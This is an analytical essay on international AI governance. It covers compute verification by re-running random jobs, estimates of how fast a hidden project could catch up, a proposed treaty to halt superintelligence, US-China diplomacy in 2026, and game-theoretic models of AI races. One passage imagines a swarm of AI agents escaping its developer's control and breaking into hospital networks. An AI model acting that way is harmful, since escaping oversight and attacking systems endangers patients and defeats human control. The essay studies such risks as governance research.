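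Inspectors could also repeat some of a data centre's computing jobs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, proposes devices that record the traffic on the data centre's network. The owner commits to a record of each job, and inspectors select some at random. A separate computer then repeats those jobs and compares the results. It has no outside connection, which limits how much the inspectors can learn about the owner's secrets.

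Random selection keeps the amount of checking fairly small. If inspectors repeat one job in every thousand, an owner who falsifies 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 10,000 false records, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. Disguising a large training run as small jobs would need millions of false records. However, a matching result proves only that the record is accurate, so inspectors would also need a list of permitted models and programs.

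The rules may have to be detailed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only the total compute used for training, or the share of chips doing training, would reveal little about whether a country was keeping to an agreement. More detailed checks would give inspectors more chances to catch cheating, but also to steal a company's methods. Theft is less of a problem under total research transparency because the methods are already public.

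Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. An earlier agreement would have to rely on cruder measures, such as switching data centres off or keeping inspectors inside them.

### How long a cheater would need

Plan A estimates that about 98.5 per cent of existing chips could be located, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The Plan A team separately estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert around 0.5 per cent of the world's compute.

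Recent estimates suggest caution about such precise figures. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the estimated number of chips smuggled to China through 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total near 2 million. The bridge-power blueprint counted only 231,000 in China in October 2025. The two figures may not cover the same facilities, but inspectors would have to resolve differences of this size before they could be confident that only 1.5 per cent was missing. They would have better access than Epoch AI had, including to factory and customer records, but the Chinese government would also have better information about any chips it wanted to hide.

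The cheater's progress would depend as much on algorithms as on chips. In the discussion below Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team says that a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. Suppose that reaching some dangerous capability would have taken a leading laboratory one year. With a thirtieth of the compute and no better algorithms, it would take 30 years. If algorithms instead made the same chips g times as effective each year, the work completed after t years would be (gᵗ − 1) / (30 ln g). Setting this equal to one gives the time the project needs:

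| Yearly improvement from better algorithms | Time for the hidden project to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 30 years |
| 1.2 times | about 10 years |
| 3 times | about 3 years |

This illustration leaves out much of what would slow a real project, including the need to avoid detection. But it shows that algorithmic progress is a problem as well as hidden chips. If a deal allowed algorithms to keep improving at the recent rate, about threefold a year, a cheater would have a good chance of catching up within a few years.

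Publishing research helps anyone who secretly breaks the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that under total research transparency, 38 per cent of progress would leak in a form a hidden project could use. If auditors and researchers worked in long-term isolation, the figure would be 7 per cent, but the public would get almost none of the information it needed to judge whether AI was safe. The plan therefore relies on regulation to slow algorithmic progress and on steering companies towards improvements that are useless without large numbers of chips.

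One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this far too weak. He argued that if researchers could talk freely, they would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, so governments should restrict AI knowledge as they once restricted knowledge of radar. Kokotajlo replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both had the method, each could use it without the other knowing. Secrecy would not keep the discovery from these two governments, which are the most able to exploit it, though it would keep it from terrorists and small states.

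The team has not settled on one estimate of the danger from hidden projects. The member who replied to Mowshowitz's readers gave about a 10 per cent chance that a hidden project would surpass top human experts before 2040 without being detected. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk at around 20 per cent, but also counts cases in which a hidden project is only on course to overtake the others and forces them to speed up. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its authors had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain.

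### An agreement to stop

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose halting the advance of general AI, possibly for decades. They presented the proposal at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and try to bring in nearly every other country. Developers could still run existing models and build specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

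The limits on training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations. The last column below shows how long 16 H100 chips would take to reach each limit, assuming each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and half of this capacity does useful work.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 2 weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring | 2 weeks to 4 years |
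| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited | More than 4 years |

The agreement would let no one keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies. The limit on training is also strict, at about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek's R1 model.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Like MAGIC's limit, theirs would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years 16 chips would do the work of nearly 3,900 today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress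 at that rate.

They therefore want to prohibit research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. They dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblower protections and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

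Verification is weakest at detecting small research efforts. A few researchers working with pen and paper need no large data centre and use no unusual amount of electricity. Inspectors might discover them only when they tested their idea on a larger scale, and a sufficiently good idea might not need a large scale. Legal research is easier to monitor under Plan A because companies must publish it, but the plan also allows far more of it.

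A country could also leave the agreement openly and, because existing data centres would remain, quickly restart large training runs. Scher and colleagues note that if members dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a milder version so that people could keep using current AI. It would rely on sanctions and, if necessary, sabotage to stop any country that broke away. Narrower agreements would delay AI development for less time. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

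Waiting would make the agreement harder to design. The agreement mostly controls training, because it assumes that nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous to run. Once a model can automate much of AI research, inspectors also have to control how people use it, which is more intrusive. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. That claim is weaker today, because Amodei has since reported that AI is speeding up its own development.

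They concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the United States' lead, expose some secrets and hurt financial markets. It would also give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computing, which an authoritarian ruler could abuse. They answer that the present race might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer the agreement if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it, but it is less persuasive to someone who expects slower progress and many competing developers.

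### Whether to build the brakes

Many people who build frontier AI now want governments to be able to slow it down. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported that these tools would make a slowdown possible if it ever became necessary. This is a much smaller request than Plan A or a halt, and someone who opposes slowing down today could still agree to it. International coordination later became the third step of Amodei's September plan.

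The statement came from employees of competing companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

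Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks countries may be in a more hopeful position. In his example, a country expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 per cent chance if its rival does. If both hold back, the eventual risk is 10 per cent. Suppose the country values extinction at 0 and a future it leads at 1. If its rival is rushing, it should rush too, because winning means both a lower risk and a future it prefers. If its rival is holding back, rushing is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future, so restraint is better if the country values a shared future at more than about 0.56.

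Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Inspection is especially useful in a stag hunt, because a country that can see its rival holding back has reason to do the same. But a government that thinks extinction is very unlikely would still rush, and Carlsmith accepts that real leaders may hold false beliefs or behave irrationally.

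His main argument for restraint is that making AI safe takes time, and in some realistic cases there will not be enough of it unless developers slow down. Anyone who accepts this but rules out slowing down has, he says, no plan for surviving those cases. He therefore wants governments to build the means to restrain AI before they know whether they will need them. He is fairly pessimistic even about domestic rules, which would require a company to satisfy an independent reviewer before proceeding, much as a nuclear plant must. International restraint seems even harder to him, but the world's dependence on a small chip supply chain gives it some chance, and he expects political attitudes to change as AI becomes more powerful.

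Carlsmith concedes that international restraint could concentrate power in whoever decides which projects may continue. It could also give up an advantage to authoritarian governments, provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, or allow computing power and unused techniques to accumulate until they produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities. It would also delay the benefits of a safe superintelligence. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If superintelligence could remove these dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than the risk they pose in a year.

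Suppose that the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year removes 2 percentage points, and later years remove less. Someone concerned only with the lives of people alive today would stop waiting after about 9 years, when the yearly gain falls below 0.75 points, while someone concerned only with the survival of civilisation would wait about 28 years, until it falls below 0.1 points. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and thinks several years of delay would probably be justified, perhaps many more.

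For the same reason, Carlsmith objects to demanding a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts before development resumes. Scher and colleagues would want years of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. Carlsmith would instead have developers meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, and let governments adjust the standard if hidden projects were catching up. That would make it easier to resume development when waiting had become the greater danger, but it would also give governments an excuse to lower the standard whenever they feared losing.

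## Would governments join, and what have they done so far?

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit how capable its AI becomes or publicly offered to share control of AGI with the other. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed to talk about AI's dangers, but over the same months each moved to tighten its control over AI technology going abroad.

### What Washington wants

The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so an American agreement on "super intelligence" may not be about AI that far surpasses people.

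The U.S. government's main aim is to stay ahead. Trump has said that beating China matters most in the AI race, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Trump rejected the idea within days. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his September 14 post saying that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, while Huang was speaking on stage, and told the audience over the speaker that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. On November 19, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules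 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The administration does intervene when it sees a threat to national security. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis by five Chinese researchers, describes two American measures. On June 2 the White House issued an executive order that relied on voluntary partnerships with AI companies and did not require them to get approval before releasing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone in response. It has since released a successor, Fable 5.2.

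According to Fudan, the June order covered citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. This is good evidence that the bridge powers are right to fear that a supplier could cut them off. It is also a bad sign for Intelsat for AGI, which would need foreign governments to trust American hosts and would need foreign researchers to work on the most advanced models.

Chip controls have been the most consistent part of American policy. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's top products. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build up their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, offering more H200s would gain Washington little in a negotiation. On November 16 the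 Commerce Department announced curbs on remote access to chips, which took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

### The Kyoto Vision

In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. The declaration is about using AI in science, not building AGI jointly. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the countries' main commitments are to give researchers more access to AI tools, scientific data and computing power, to try new ways of funding research, and to support early-career scientists. IANS does not mention a shared laboratory, shared ownership of models or limits on training.

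Six of the nine countries that MacAskill proposes as founders of Intelsat for AGI signed the declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands did not. The other signatories include the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, so Washington did not limit the group to democracies. The declaration shows that the United States can bring together a fairly large group around AI when it asks very little of them. It is weak evidence that the same countries would stop training their own frontier models, or that Washington would give them a veto.

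### How Beijing sees the slowdown

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers who took a similar view. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation but also wanted to deny it chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people believe AI will settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

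The ministry treated one executive's essay as American policy, although Trump had denounced it. But the ministry's suspicion looks more reasonable after November. Amodei had asked Washington to help slow AI down and to close China's access to rented chips. Washington has since restricted the rented chips but has not adopted the slowdown. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that American talk about safety leads to limits on China but not on the United States.

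Fudan's analysis, published in June, gives a fuller account of why a pause might fail. It responds to an earlier Anthropic proposal, under which leading laboratories in several countries would slow down or pause together if each could verify that the others had done so. The Fudan researchers make three practical objections:

- Inspectors can find missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and no independent body yet exists to check. Eight American technology firms have also agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where outsiders can see even less.
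- Developers now update models within weeks or months, so several generations might pass while diplomats negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, and no agreement could cover them all.

The last objection is the weakest, because it applies to research on algorithms but not to frontier training runs. The concern about speed is serious for an agreement that names particular models, but less so for one that limits compute or requires tests.

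The researchers also doubt Anthropic's motives. The company confidentially filed to go public three days before it proposed the pause, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. They add, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Neither point shows that the danger is exaggerated, since a company can profit from a true warning. But the Chinese government might be a target of those operations, which gives it a reason to distrust Anthropic's proposal for a pause.

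China has not rejected all cooperation on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Chinese officials described it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI. It would be a forum for governments, without a monopoly like MAGIC's or an AGI laboratory. It would also give China a leading role in writing the rules, much as American proposals would for the United States.

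On October 16, 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of Chinese AI through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Officials would have to learn which companies had which models, which could give Beijing some of the administrative capacity that a verified agreement would need. But because the rules exempt public technology, they would do little to reduce the risk of someone downloading a capable open model and misusing it.

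### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI has asked for several kinds of government action in 2026. The Express Tribune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that in May it backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set AI standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). His offer resembles the incentive in Amodei's first plan and MacAskill's benefits for countries in good standing. On September 9, OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

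OpenAI made its most detailed international request on September 21, just before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, and for common ways to measure AI systems and report incidents. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the effort.

Common measurements would be useful under almost any arrangement. If American and Chinese testers used different methods, they could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed an agreed limit. Companies have started on part of this work. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, will write shared specifications for assessing AI, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. But shared specifications don't settle how much danger to allow. The September proposal also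 lists building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals, while Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival states treat a project made up of such systems as grounds for sabotage.

On November 30, OpenAI came closer to asking for a limit on AI capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

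According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks governments could most easily agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks agreeing on a common requirement to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

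Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). China's commerce ministry announced that officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25.

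During the visit, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on AI's risks and benefits, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Associated Press found no major breakthrough, though some analysts thought the working groups could stop later disputes from escalating. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China's official account, matches the American account on the channel and the dialogue.

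The channel's value will depend on details that neither government had made public by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents escaped its developer's control and began breaking into Chinese hospital networks. A quick warning would help China protect its patients and might persuade it that the attack was not deliberate. It would also reveal to a rival that an American laboratory had lost control of a powerful system. If the governments have not decided in advance which incidents they must report, American officials would have to weigh those benefits against that disclosure during the emergency.

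Bessent set out an agenda for the dialogue on November 10. He wanted the talks to cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Testing before release is the second of Amodei's three levels, so the governments have at least raised it for discussion.

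After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding resembles the narrow ban that Amodei considered easiest, but neither government has announced a means of verification. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

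### What exists and what governments have refused

Governments have refused some of these arrangements and never formally considered others, which leaves more room for them to change their minds.

| Arrangement | What already exists | What governments have refused or not taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Entente | An American lead, chip controls and a supply-chain group of allies | Trump has rejected the slowdown that Amodei now wants |
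| Joint project with China | A dialogue and a planned incident channel | Neither government has proposed a shared laboratory, and Trump opposes global rules |
| Intelsat for AGI | Cooperation on AI in science through the Kyoto Vision | Washington has not offered allies shares, votes or a veto |
| Open global investment | Private AI companies, at least one of which has filed to sell shares to the public | Washington has not promised foreign shareholders special protection from seizure |
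| Bridge-power project | A planned European laboratory and bidding for large data centres | Governments have not committed enough money to reach the frontier |
| Mutual deterrence | The ability to spy on and sabotage data centres, and plans for military crisis communications | Neither superpower has announced a red line for AI development |
| Verified agreement | Outside evaluators at some American companies, and planned talks on testing | Trump has rejected a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry called the American debate about it "fear-mongering" |

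Advocates such as Carlsmith and MacAskill mostly expect governments to act when AI's growing power alarms them, as it alarmed Amodei. The bridge powers might decide to act if they lost access to American models for longer than they did in June. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, want the American and Chinese governments to talk regularly before any crisis.

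A shock could also make governments less cooperative. Although an accident at an American laboratory might persuade Washington to slow down, a sudden Chinese breakthrough would probably persuade it to speed up. When the Commerce Department decided in June that two American models posed a security risk, it responded by denying foreigners access to them.

The Cold War suggests that rival governments can agree on limits, but may take too long to do so for AI. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If AI diplomacy moved at the same pace, the channel agreed in 2026 would lead to limits in 2035. That is five years after superintelligence would arrive in the *AI 2040* scenario if nobody made a deal.

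## Which arrangement most lowers the risk of catastrophe?

If diplomacy moves as slowly as it did in the Cold War, the AI race will go on for years before any treaty limits it. The usual fear is that developers in a race will take risks they would not take without rivals. Most formal models of this deal with accidents and loss of control. War and misuse need separate treatment, because an arrangement that slows a race can still provoke an attack or give more people access to dangerous models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds authoritarian lock-in as a fourth source of catastrophe, but that belongs under the test of pluralism.

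### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

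A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The table uses their formulas with μ = 1 to show the chance of disaster when every team has chosen its best safety level in response to the others.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
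|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this case. The one exception in the model is that extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

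In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This doesn't necessarily count against international inspections, even though they tell rivals about one another. Their main purpose is to help rivals keep an agreement, and the teams in the model can't make one.

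When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, capped at 1. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking.

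Doubling the lead therefore improves safety as much as halving the enmity. Supporters of the entente can cite the model in favour of a bigger lead, but so can supporters of a joint project, since Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and encouraging groups to merge. The model can't settle the dispute because its leader gets ahead by luck, whereas a real coalition has to act to get ahead, and its rival will react. If export controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would still be 0.6.

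### When rivals hold back

These teams choose their precautions once, but real developers can change speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

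If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the leader stops at some point to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

Suppose two firms are equally advanced, racing would raise their profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety advances at half their top speed. If racing carried a disaster risk above 10 per cent a year, both firms would find it more profitable to move only as fast as safety does. This assumes they count only their own lost profits, so a firm that also cared about other people would slow down at a lower level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

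In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with the earlier result about ignorance. Knowing that a rival is close is a reason to gamble in a single contest, but in a long one, each firm can respond if it sees the other speed up, which discourages both from speeding up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In its model, a disaster would hurt every player equally, so it cancels out of each player's decision whether to wait, and even an enormous one deters nobody. This reasoning makes sense if a rival would soon deploy something just as dangerous anyway, but less so for a leader well ahead of everyone else, because its pause would postpone the danger.

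The size of the winner's advantage also affects the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents this advantage as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything, and has countries weigh the risk of a disaster against what they would lose by coming second. In an example in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms keep improving their models until the danger outweighs the proportional gain from going further. That gain is β + γ/2, where β is how fast the prize grows and γ is how strongly the market favours the better model. If β is 0.1 and γ is 0.2, the firms accept twice as much danger as they would if they always split the prize evenly.

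This supports shared ownership in principle, provided that the people who run the companies would share the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about three competing laboratories. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4 per cent. The contest for commercial leadership explains most of the difference, and one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less.

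Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the results are not independent evidence of how dangerous racing is, but they are more useful for comparing policies. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit and no penalties. Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race.

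### Does a lead buy caution?

The entente's safety argument is that a leader has time to slow down. Finke cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A lead of that size could allow a pause longer than seven months, because a follower that learns by copying has less to copy as it gets closer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper about rival countries, Gan (2026) assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. That requires the follower to initially get 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

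Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36, so a year's pause before the dangerous period began would cut a 75 per cent risk to about 39 per cent. Both of Gan's inputs come from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. The leader would also have lost its lead by the end of the year, and its rival might not intend to pause.

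A leader would use its lead this way only if its domestic competitors stopped too and it thought its own system was dangerous. It would also have to accept that it might come second, which is hard for anyone who sought the lead because they feared the rival.

There is little direct evidence about what leaders do, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on the question with ordinary people. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

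The main analysis covered 338 players and supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a 90 per cent maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that after a rival played unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high. Players also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. After both players had played safe, each step of lead cut the leader's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

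This somewhat supports the idea that a lead makes people more careful. But the estimates imply no such effect for leaders who had just played unsafe, and a company that got ahead by cutting corners is the more worrying case. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. A few rounds between strangers are also weak evidence of how a government would behave in a contest it thought would decide its future.

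The signs from the industry are discouraging. Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that the leading laboratories use around half their compute for AI research and development, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). He wanted them to cut this to about 10 per cent. The AI Futures Project expects whoever wins the race to have only a small lead and not to slow down unilaterally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also points out that developers willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence. The eventual leader could then be less cautious than the average competitor.

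A government could force its leading companies to slow down, but the effect on total risk depends on the type of rule. In August the AI Futures Project suggested several options for domestic regulation, including a cap on risk, a rule that companies could automate research only with models at least nine months old, and minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety work. It argues that slowing American laboratories would slow China too, since China would have less to copy. Gan finds that rules like the first two can lower the risk from the leader's own AI and still raise the total risk if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader most towards the end, when a less careful follower can draw level with a very powerful system. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period instead.

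A lead therefore gives the leader time to be cautious, but it still needs a rule that makes it slow down and some way to hold its rival back. Export controls could hold the rival back for a few years. A verified agreement could restrain both the leader and its rival if it held.

### When is a deal worth the risk of cheating?

Whether a deal is safer than racing depends on how likely it is to fail through secret cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A deal that both sides keep carries 5 per cent, because building advanced AI slowly is still dangerous. A deal that fails through secret cheating carries 20 per cent, because the cheater rushes while the other side waits. If p is the chance of such a failure, the deal's total risk is 20p + 5(1 − p) per cent, which is lower than the risk from racing if p is below one third.

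The break-even chance of failure, at which a deal is as risky as racing, is (R − H) / (F − H), where R is the risk from racing, H the risk if the deal holds and F the risk if it fails.

Racing is more dangerous if AI systems are hard to control, if the competitors are closely matched, or if competition prevents joint work on safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk. At that level, the deal in the example would be better than racing if its chance of failing were below two thirds. If the risk from racing were 20 per cent, even a deal certain to fail would be no worse. If it were 6 per cent, the deal would be worthwhile only if its chance of failing were below one in 15.

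If a deal holds, the risk depends mostly on whether people use the extra time well. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and then press ahead, so he would prefer a complete halt. If he is right and a slowdown reduced the risk only to 8 per cent, the break-even chance of failure would fall to one in six. Better ways of testing whether a model is safe would raise it.

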